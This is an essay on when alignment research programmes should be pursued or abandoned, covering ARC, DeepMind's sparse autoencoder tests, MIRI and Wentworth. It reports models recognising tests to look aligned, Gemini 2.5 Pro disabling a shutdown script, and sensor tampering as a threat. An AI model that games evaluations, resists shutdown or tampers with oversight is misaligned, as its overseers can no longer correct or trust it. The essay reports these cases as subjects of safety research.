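In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a scientific theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which makes sense when it has solved more of the important problems than its rivals. Scientists can have good reason to pursue a theory, or work on it, much earlier, if it is solving problems faster than its rivals. Laudan thought that Galileo's physics deserved pursuit while Aristotle's could still explain far more.

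In alignment, accepting an approach would mean relying on it to make a powerful AI safe. One serious failure story is a good reason not to rely on an approach until someone has answered the story or shown that it is extremely unlikely, since being wrong could kill everyone. It is a much weaker reason not to pursue the approach.

Christiano's work at ARC fits Laudan's distinction. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, so he doesn't accept that the approach will work. He pursues it because he thinks the next few years of work could lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and that very few other options compete with it.

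ARC would also do fairly well on Laudan's test of speed. *Competing with sampling* reports the fastest progress at ARC since its writer first came there as an intern in 2022. But ARC measured this progress against a goal it had just chosen, and the progress may have been fast because random networks are easier than trained ones. Laudan's test can mislead alignment researchers because they can solve many problems quickly without solving the ones that would make AI safe.

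### Programmes that progress and programmes that decay

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought in the 1970s that people should judge a research programme, his term for a series of theories, over time. A programme's supporters protect its *hard core* of claims by changing the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. The programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away failures.

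One failed prediction isn't enough to tell whether a theory is wrong or a relevant fact is missing. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

In Lakatos's terms, ARC's hard core is the claim that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation. If a simple argument gives the wrong estimate for some network, ARC's researchers infer that a better argument exists, so no single failure could refute the claim. Lakatos would not object to that, but he would ask whether the programme has made new predictions that came true. ARC has made some progress of this kind. The matching sampling principle implies that good estimators exist for many kinds of network, and ARC has found a few. But ARC also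 replaced its earlier plan with one whose progress was easier to measure, and a critic could call that explaining away a failure. Success on trained networks would answer that critic much better than further success on random ones. In mid-2026 Christiano said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

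Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, pointed out that scientists can't use these standards to decide when to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover, as several have, so a scientist who has waited ten years can always argue for waiting another. Lakatos largely conceded this, but thought she could reasonably stay if she was honest about the programme's record and the risk.

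Alignment researchers have a deadline that most scientists don't. If powerful AI arrives in five years, an approach that needs twenty to overcome its problems can't help, even if it is right. The deadline limits how long researchers can usefully wait, but they can't work out from it whether to drop the approach this year or next.

What she should conclude from another year depends on what she expected to see in it. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose that probability is 50% over a year, and that a sound programme would never look like a failure. Starting from a 10% chance of success, ARC would have a 45% chance of learning within the year that it had failed. If it learned no such thing, its chance of success should rise to

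0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18%

If a programme would look the same after a year whether or not it was sound, it would stay at 10%, and Feyerabend's objection would apply fully.

The calculation applies to ARC only if its researchers can recognise failure. Christiano has said in advance that ARC is prepared to give up a method for explaining networks if the method scales worse than the training that produces the networks. But this condition applies to each method separately, so ARC could keep replacing methods for years without giving up the programme.

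## Two groups that changed direction

Unlike ARC, which has replaced its methods but kept its programme, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its programme in 2025. The team works on *mechanistic interpretability*, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. It used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. In March 2025 it cut back research on its main tool, the sparse autoencoder, after disappointing experiments. In December it announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering. The experiments support the March decision much better than the December one.

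### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token by an *activation*, a list of a few thousand numbers. People can rarely interpret a single number in the list, because the model seems to represent many more concepts than the list has numbers. It spreads each concept over many numbers, which it also uses for other concepts.

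A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each active feature, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

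The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the method works, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as question marks or mentions of living rooms. Researchers don't have to label the concepts beforehand, so the method might reveal some they would never have thought to look for.

The DeepMind team hoped that autoencoders would give it a readable version of any activation, which would make many other problems in interpretability far easier. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people went further and saw autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes, which they could use to establish that the model was safe.

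Nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check an autoencoder's features against the correct ones. They mostly compared autoencoders by their reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Lower error was better, but nobody could say how low it had to be before the features would help with safety.

### The test of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team looked for more direct evidence. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with hard safety problems, they should already be able to do something that simpler tools could not. They chose the task of detecting from a model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful.

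The usual tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw numbers in an activation. Researchers train it on labelled examples, and it may rely on accidental patterns in them. The team expected a classifier that used only a handful of autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because having only a few meaningful concepts to use would make it less likely to rely on such patterns.

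They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The harmful requests came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing. It made others harmless by changing the task, for example to only counting the words in the text. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

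The score was the probability that a classifier would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind. But it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to do better.

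The team trained the autoencoders further on chats, in case they had seen too little conversation, but this closed only about half the gap. It also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower when they were unfamiliar. The autoencoders were therefore discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

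The features did help clean the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison. That also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the features are.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they imagined a practitioner who tries five standard kinds of classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They then added autoencoder classifiers to the options. In ordinary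 conditions, the practitioner would have picked one for 14 of the tasks, and the average score on new data would have fallen slightly.

They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured meaningful features. In separate experiments, they cut the training examples to as few as two, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. The autoencoders gave no meaningful average advantage in any of them. On eight other tasks, the inputs changed between training and testing. For example, a classifier trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on sentences in another language. On these tasks, the autoencoder classifiers often did worse than the linear ones.

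These two studies are not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both, and the studies' main results come from the same model and largely the same published autoencoders. A flaw in those autoencoders could have spoiled both sets of results, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a second model with different autoencoders.

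### How much the failures showed

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also considered other groups' poor results on different tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. The researchers argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

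Several weak results can add up in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool would fail 60% of such tests if it were a big step forward and 90% if it were a minor one. Someone who starts out 50% confident that autoencoders are a big step should drop to 40% after one failure and to about 12% after five, if the failures are independent. If all five came from the same badly trained autoencoders, they would count for little more than one.

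Marks argued that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts that people can understand. He expected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. If such classifiers don't generalise better, he thought, people need interpretability less than they believed, and autoencoders are not especially to blame. Another reader pointed out that the researchers had started from a human concept, harmful intent, and searched for it in the model, which might use a slightly different concept. An autoencoder that found the model's version would do worse on this task, even though that version is what interpretability researchers want to find. A fairer test might be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

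A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that the team had changed its mind because of all the failures together, and that colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts.

Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder would do best. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, so a classifier with few features could rely on them just as easily. Better autoencoders would fix neither problem. Another possible explanation was that the existing autoencoders had learned the relevant concepts badly, in which case better training might help. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

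The decision in March fitted this uncertainty fairly well. The team stopped basic research on autoencoders for the time being, kept using them to explore models and datasets, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the autoencoders' main faults. The team gave up little, because it could resume the work later.

### From one tool to the whole programme

The wider change came in December with Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Models had also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. Studying this behaviour involved large models, long reasoning and tool use, and most interpretability techniques worked poorly in those conditions. The team also thought powerful AI might well arrive within two to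 five years, and it wanted work that would be useful by then.

Its main illustration is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to test recognition while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoder features did no better, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have expected autoencoders to make this job easier. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but the team doesn't think it did.

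The real goal in this example is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Since researchers can't experiment on future models, they can try to keep a current one from recognizing tests. The team calls this a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models chosen because success would be evidence of progress on the real goal.

The team thinks it should have judged autoencoders by proxy tasks from the start. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but felt it had learned little in its first six months about whether they could make activations readable. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what to conclude from a smaller error. Error was likely to fall whether or not autoencoders would ever help with safety, so these improvements could hardly change anyone's confidence in them. The team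 learned far more from its experiments on harmful intent, which could have gone either way.

A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes openly that it ought to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and miss every strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the task without advancing the real goal, and to change the task when that happens.

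In one of its own projects, the team examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They added a sentence to the prompt saying shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. The team now recommends trying simple methods like this first and puts time limits on open-ended exploration.

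### What the team did not claim to have proved

The finding that autoencoders lose to linear probes on these tasks does not show that complete reverse-engineering is unachievable. The team doesn't count autoencoders as reverse-engineering, because autoencoders leave too much of each activation unexplained and describe what a model represents rather than how it computes.

The team has other reasons to think complete reverse-engineering is still very far off. Larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, and the remaining error doesn't appear to be going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment misleads researchers about what the first part did. Models also increasingly act through long chains of text and tool use, which makes the whole process harder to explain. Despite these serious difficulties, the team says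 it can't rule out that ambitious goals could be achieved with enough time and investment.

The team thinks one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks than by trying to reverse-engineer networks. That could be true even if reverse-engineering would eventually succeed. Switching is also fairly easy, because the team found that its skills carried over to the new work, so the new direction doesn't have to be much better to justify the move.

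The evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence about autoencoders. Google DeepMind gives examples of useful projects, but it chose them itself, and nobody has measured how much either kind of work lowers the risk from advanced AI. The team says its confidence really comes from the lessons of many projects. Those lessons may be a good basis for its own decision, but outsiders can't check them the way they can check a score on 3,850 prompts.

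### Whether planning for impact prevents discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that this kind of planning steers people away from important scientific discoveries. He wrote that such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that usually nobody can state a theory of change for them in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years, and trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

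Ngo worries about where pragmatic work leads. He distinguishes scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering that makes models somewhat more aligned, and from work that mainly persuades politicians and company leaders. He thinks ambitious interpretability was an attempt at science, while pragmatic interpretability is an attempt at engineering that could drift into persuasion. For example, a method that stops models from recognising tests could help developers repair a model, or merely provide better evidence for a memo meant to persuade.

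Rohin Shah, a colleague of the team at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress happens through incremental approaches. He named several that he thinks could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and using AI to help people supervise other AI. Such a method could solve the problem even though people might not know beforehand that it had. He added that if the chance of success is neither very high nor very low, many modest improvements should be able to raise it.

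Ngo later withdrew some of his wording, including the complaint that everyone seemed to have given up. He said engineering might well reduce the risk, though he still thinks this would take luck. He also thinks much of this work could do harm, and he can't tell whether it helps on balance. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Shah answered that almost any action could backfire, and that he expects incremental work to reduce the risk substantially overall.

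Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view because, as with Copernicus, people remember the scientists who succeeded. Another commenter noted that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, but that the field put this aside when it began to pursue measurable performance.

Google DeepMind partly accepts Ngo's point. It says that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, that some of the field should do it, and that team members disagree about how much of it to do. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

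If breakthroughs are rare and very valuable, a few disappointing years are weak evidence about whether to continue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a breakthrough is worth 100 pragmatic projects. If one ambitious project in 50 produces a breakthrough, ambitious work is twice as valuable as pragmatic work. If only one in 200 does, it is half as valuable. The chance that twenty ambitious projects all fail is 67% in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still assign about a 42% probability to the better one after twenty failures. To learn faster, researchers need some sign of progress that appears before the breakthrough.

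### The case for continuing

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published within days of the DeepMind post, claims that ambitious work does have such signs. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He wants to understand neural networks fully but concedes that this might not be possible.

He gives two reasons to try. The first is that some explanations of a model's behaviour, such as alignment and scheming, are hard to tell apart from outside. He compares a researcher who studies only behaviour to a programmer who debugs by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who can step through the program as it runs often finds that several of her assumptions were wrong. The second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from present models, and a researcher who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes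 would break it. He says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and their users just hope they will last long enough.

Gao measures progress by how well an explanation holds up in tests inside the network. For example, researchers can identify a *circuit*, the small part of a network that they think produces some behaviour, and replace everything outside it with average values. If the behaviour remains, they have some evidence that the circuit produces it.

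In 2022, researchers traced one simple language task to a circuit with more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation still left out a large part of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models designed to have few connections, so the comparison is not quite fair to the older work. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, and he hopes for a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018.

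This answers the complaint that ambitious work has no feedback, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind team's standard, which is that ambitious work should also be shown to help on tasks. Circuits might get simpler without showing whether the method is useful, just as reconstruction error fell for a year without showing whether the tool was useful. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, but it also means nobody is close to full understanding yet.

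One reader doubted that the goal makes sense. A model contains far more detail than a person can hold in her head, and to answer even one question with certainty, she would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If she settles for approximate answers, it is unclear how her work differs from pragmatic work. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they might produce new tools and suit future systems better.

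Another reader gave a stronger argument for Gao's side. If developers improve a model until a pragmatic tool finds no more bad reasoning, they may only hide the problem. Wentworth had the same fear about training on human ratings. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. This reader thought the existing ambitious projects could produce something useful with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. Whether that justifies starting now depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives.

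### Results from 2026

The most discussed interpretability result of the following summer gives some support to both sides. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it could put into words. They took the idea from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes then or later, averaged over positions in a thousand texts:

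J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Applying J_ℓ to an activation and translating the result into the model's vocabulary gives a short list of words the model is disposed to say.

These words often name steps in the model's reasoning that don't appear in its output. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the experiments. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage, the model reported that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. In a model that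 Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

Ngo could point out that this project began with a scientific question about how models think and led to useful tools and a new way to train models. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved when nobody interrupted it. The DeepMind team could reply that it allows for curiosity as long as researchers check their insights on real tasks, as Gurnee and colleagues did. It could add that Gurnee's team got these results with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

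Nanda, who wrote one of the outside commentaries, repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He found this scientific claim by far the most interesting part of the paper. He rated the lens as about as useful as autoencoders, good for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less good for confirming them. He noted that the lens finds the quantities a model stores but shows little about how the model computes them.

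The result is therefore little help with complete reverse-engineering. Dehaene and colleagues report that the activity the lens picks out accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form misses concepts that take more than one token to write. ARC's trouble with even the simplest networks is further evidence that complete reverse-engineering is hard. The DeepMind team's doubts about this ambitious goal look reasonable so far, though nobody has shown that ten more years of work would not achieve it.

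### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed direction earlier and for different reasons. It spent most of its history on the mathematical theory of how to build an advanced AI that people could safely direct. In 2018 it announced that it had begun new research directions, including a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align. It also said it would keep most of the results private by default.

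In a strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI said this research had fallen short of its hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer confident enough in it to keep it as the institute's main effort. MIRI continued some of its other theoretical work and began looking for a better plan.

In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI said it now put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. It considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, so it would try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public that made this case.

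MIRI's leaders relied on their judgement of how far the research had come, how far it still had to go and how little time was left, rather than on an experiment in which their method lost to a simpler one. Theoretical research rarely offers more decisive evidence, and the people doing it may well be the best judges of its prospects. But MIRI had kept the work private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had failed, whether the institute had the wrong people for them, or whether a few more years would have been enough. By contrast, the DeepMind team published its results on autoencoders, so Marks could see what the team had done and argue that it had drawn the wrong lesson.

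The DeepMind team's December decision resembles MIRI's more than its March decision does, because it too depended on a judgement that an ambitious programme was progressing slowly and that time might be short. Ngo sees a difference in what the two groups gave up. He thinks MIRI's older researchers at least knew what fundamental progress would feel like, and he fears that younger ones will abandon the aim of making it before they understand it. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that such progress is no longer plausible.

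MIRI moved much further from its old work than the DeepMind researchers did. They still study models and can use most of their skills, while a mathematician who moves into policy can no longer use much of her training. MIRI could accept that loss because it thought its old direction had almost no value. If alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, a campaign for an international halt can be the better choice even if it will probably fail.

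Each group might change direction again, but for different reasons. The DeepMind team could return to autoencoder research if someone developed a much better autoencoder, no matter how soon powerful AI was expected. MIRI put its theoretical research aside mainly because it thought there was too little time, and its new strategy is an attempt to gain more. If governments agreed to a long halt, that research might be worth doing again.

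## What keeps researchers from changing direction

The DeepMind team and MIRI both changed direction and publicly explained why. John Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers ought to change direction too. In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem, he accuses the large majority of them of *streetlighting*, or working on what is easy to study instead of what matters. The word comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

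Wentworth takes streetlighting as given and tries to explain how it came about. He doesn't try to prove the accusation, because answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. Instead, he refers readers to other essays and apologises for being unfair to the people whose work he dismisses. A researcher who rejects the accusation can still use the explanation to check whether any of it applies to her.

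### Why easy problems keep their researchers

His explanation is mostly about which researchers stay. One of his two imagined researchers, Alice, left her hard problem when she made no progress, but she might instead have continued until she burned out or her funders noticed that she had produced nothing. The other, Bob, keeps his funding for easier work because people can see him making progress on something, while hardly anyone can measure how much his work improves humanity's chances.

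A field can become lopsided this way without anyone reasoning badly or changing their mind about which problems matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year half of those on the hard problem leave, but only a tenth of those on the easy one. After three years about 12 people are left on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so roughly 85% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem.

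Wentworth grants that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Just as many researchers would work on them either way, so the popularity of a research direction is weak evidence for or against it. Bob's results show that he can do the first step in his theory of change, but they may not be evidence of whether the later steps would work on a much more capable system. Alice came across evidence of failure in the course of her work, but Bob would have to look for it, and he has no pressing reason to.

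Wentworth thinks AI companies select views in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's view can be loosely read as sometimes permitting a race. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more permissive of racing than Paul's own. Sam could be a cynic who needs political cover, or he could be sincerely worried and bad at noticing when he is rationalising.

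The names are thinly disguised, but Wentworth gives no evidence that this happened at any real company. Some selection of this kind is very likely, because people who think racing is unacceptable will rarely found or run a company that races. But it can't be complete, since Anthropic employs Hubinger, who argues in public that alignment remains unsolved. He also supports handing the research over to AI, which is a more convenient view at a company that builds AI. If all of an employee's colleagues share the company's view, she should give their agreement less weight than agreement among the same number of strangers, because the company chose her colleagues.

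### Turning away from the hard part

Newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to fund or reject them, which selection does not explain. To explain it, Wentworth imagines a third researcher, Carol, who works on the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she faces the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, flinches within seconds and goes back to something easier.

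The researcher finds reasons for working on an easier problem after she has chosen it. She might add an assumption that makes the original problem simpler and claim that it can't be solved otherwise, as the players in Arnold's puzzle workshop did. She might call her work a useful partial step, or say that it is meant for near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. If someone talks her out of one reason, she soon finds another. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers whether the easier problem brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because her friends treat her work as useful.

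All of her stated reasons can be good ones. Leike, for example, holds a view close to the claim that near-term AI can solve the harder problem, and he has argued for it. If a researcher who flinched and one who thought carefully are equally likely to give the same reason, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of which kind of researcher she is. Her critic then has to examine the reason itself, which Wentworth leaves for elsewhere. An account that treats every defence as a rationalisation is very hard to refute, because nothing the researcher says can count in her favour.

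Both sides appeal to bias. Wentworth attributes the popularity of tractable work to comfort, and the DeepMind team attributes the popularity of open-ended work to enjoyment. Both may be right about different people, but neither bias determines which work is more valuable.

To test the flinching story, we need a situation where it predicts something a careful researcher wouldn't do. The two might differ when the stated reason for a project fails. The flinching story predicts that Carol would keep her project and find a new reason, while someone who meant what she said would at least reconsider. The DeepMind team did reconsider, and cut back its autoencoder research after disappointing tests. This is a single case, and the team may be unusual, but it doesn't fit the flinching story.

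Wentworth thinks people avoid the hard problems mainly because they can't see a way to approach them. He says seeing one takes roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, which only years of study can provide. He blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because the clubs attract fairly ordinary science students. He would rather recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community. His evidence is his own experience, including at ILIAD, a theory conference where most attendees seemed to see ways to approach the hard problems. But seeing an approach doesn't guarantee progress, and people who had given up on theory were unlikely to attend.

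If he is right about ability, his diagnosis gives most current researchers little reason to move to the hard problems, because they would make no progress on them. Bob could then be right to stay where he is, or to leave for governance as Alice did.

### What scientists lose by changing topic

Alignment is too young and small a field to have much data on pivots, so the best evidence comes from other sciences. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their own earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) add that those who moved further also had less success getting published. They report that Hill's team found support for an explanation that researchers' expertise, reputation and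 contacts are tied to the community they leave.

A reviewer assessed the study under an earlier title in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The reviewer praised its data and broad scope but thought it underexplored the benefits of pivoting. Some of the penalty might also be explained by changes in journals' preferences or by the timing of rewards, for example if work in an unfamiliar area takes longer to attract citations.

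*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports a similar pattern from comparing each researcher with herself at different times. When her specialisation rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, her papers received about 25.7% more citations. Experienced researchers gained less from specialising, but it did not harm researchers at any career stage in the data.

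These are correlations, and people often change topic because the old one is going badly. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, highly productive scientists switched topics less than others in the first twelve years or so of their careers, and more later on. One explanation offered for the early pattern is that some young scientists switch because their topic is dull or too hard to make progress on. Their low output would then be a cause of switching as well as a possible result.

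The later pattern fits a prediction in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*. Every choice of problem builds on the expertise, reputation and contacts a scientist already has, so she should narrow her interests until she finds the work that establishes her reputation. She can broaden them later, when a failed project would do her less harm. An alignment researcher in her second year has not reached that safer stage, although she also has less expertise to lose.

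When outside events push scientists to change topics, it is less likely that only struggling scientists do so. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) covers American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. They had serious trouble getting funding, and many shifted their topics. Pivoting was again associated with lower citation impact, but the scientists who stayed closer to their old topics lost more funding. The scientists still chose how far to move, so here too the pivot may not have caused these differences. Even so, a researcher can't judge a pivot only by the citations it might lose, because staying might lose funding.

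### Lost skill or a cool reception

A researcher who changes direction could have less impact because her work in the new area is worse, or because people there pay less attention to good work by someone they don't know. Evidence from PhD applicants helps a little in separating these two explanations, because applicants have hardly any reputation or professional network to leave behind.

Xiang and colleagues studied all 171,347 PhD applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The team measured the distance between two subjects by how much the text of published abstracts differed between them. They then compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, adjusting for grades, test scores, previous university and other characteristics. A change of subject of average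 distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, against an overall admission rate of 15.0%. A 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, would have lowered it by about as much.

Pivoters who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, the average pivoter's rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than that of a student who had stayed in the same subject. The two groups published about as much and received about as many citations. On the main measure of distance, pivoters were no more likely to reach the top fifth of their cohort, so there was no sign that pivoting offered a small chance of exceptional success.

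Admitted students who had changed fields had publication records similar to their classmates', which suggests that admissions committees were partly responding to a real difficulty, such as coursework that takes time to make up. If the committees were merely prejudiced against outsiders, they would have admitted only exceptionally good ones, who should then have outperformed their classmates. This test is rough because it compares typical students rather than those who only just got in, and because readers in the new field might also undervalue outsiders' papers. The similar records are also mildly encouraging, because they suggest that people who move early, and whom a committee thinks capable, recover most of what they lack.

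The admission penalty shrank by about three-quarters when a recommendation came from someone who published in the new field, though on the main measure this could be due to chance. This result could support either explanation. The letter may have reassured a sceptical committee, or applicants with such letters may have already done real work in the field and so had less to learn.

An alignment researcher who changes direction has to learn any skills she lacks, but she may be able to avoid a cool reception by working with someone the new field already trusts. How much the reception matters depends on her theory of change. A method that engineers at an AI company use can reduce risk even if no academic cites it, but work meant to persuade other researchers fails if they ignore it.

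For the same reason, she can't use a percentage from these studies as the switching cost in the value formula. They mostly measure citations, admissions and funding rather than risk reduced. Autoencoders and behavioural tests are also much closer to each other than physics and sociology are. But even a short move may put her at a disadvantage. Before adjusting for grades and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that applicants who moved to a nearby subject had about as large a disadvantage as those who moved further.

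### Fields that change when their leaders die

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win because their opponents die, not because those opponents change their minds. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. Among 12,935 leading scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

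After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the loss. These newcomers came mainly from other fields and drew on different earlier research. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

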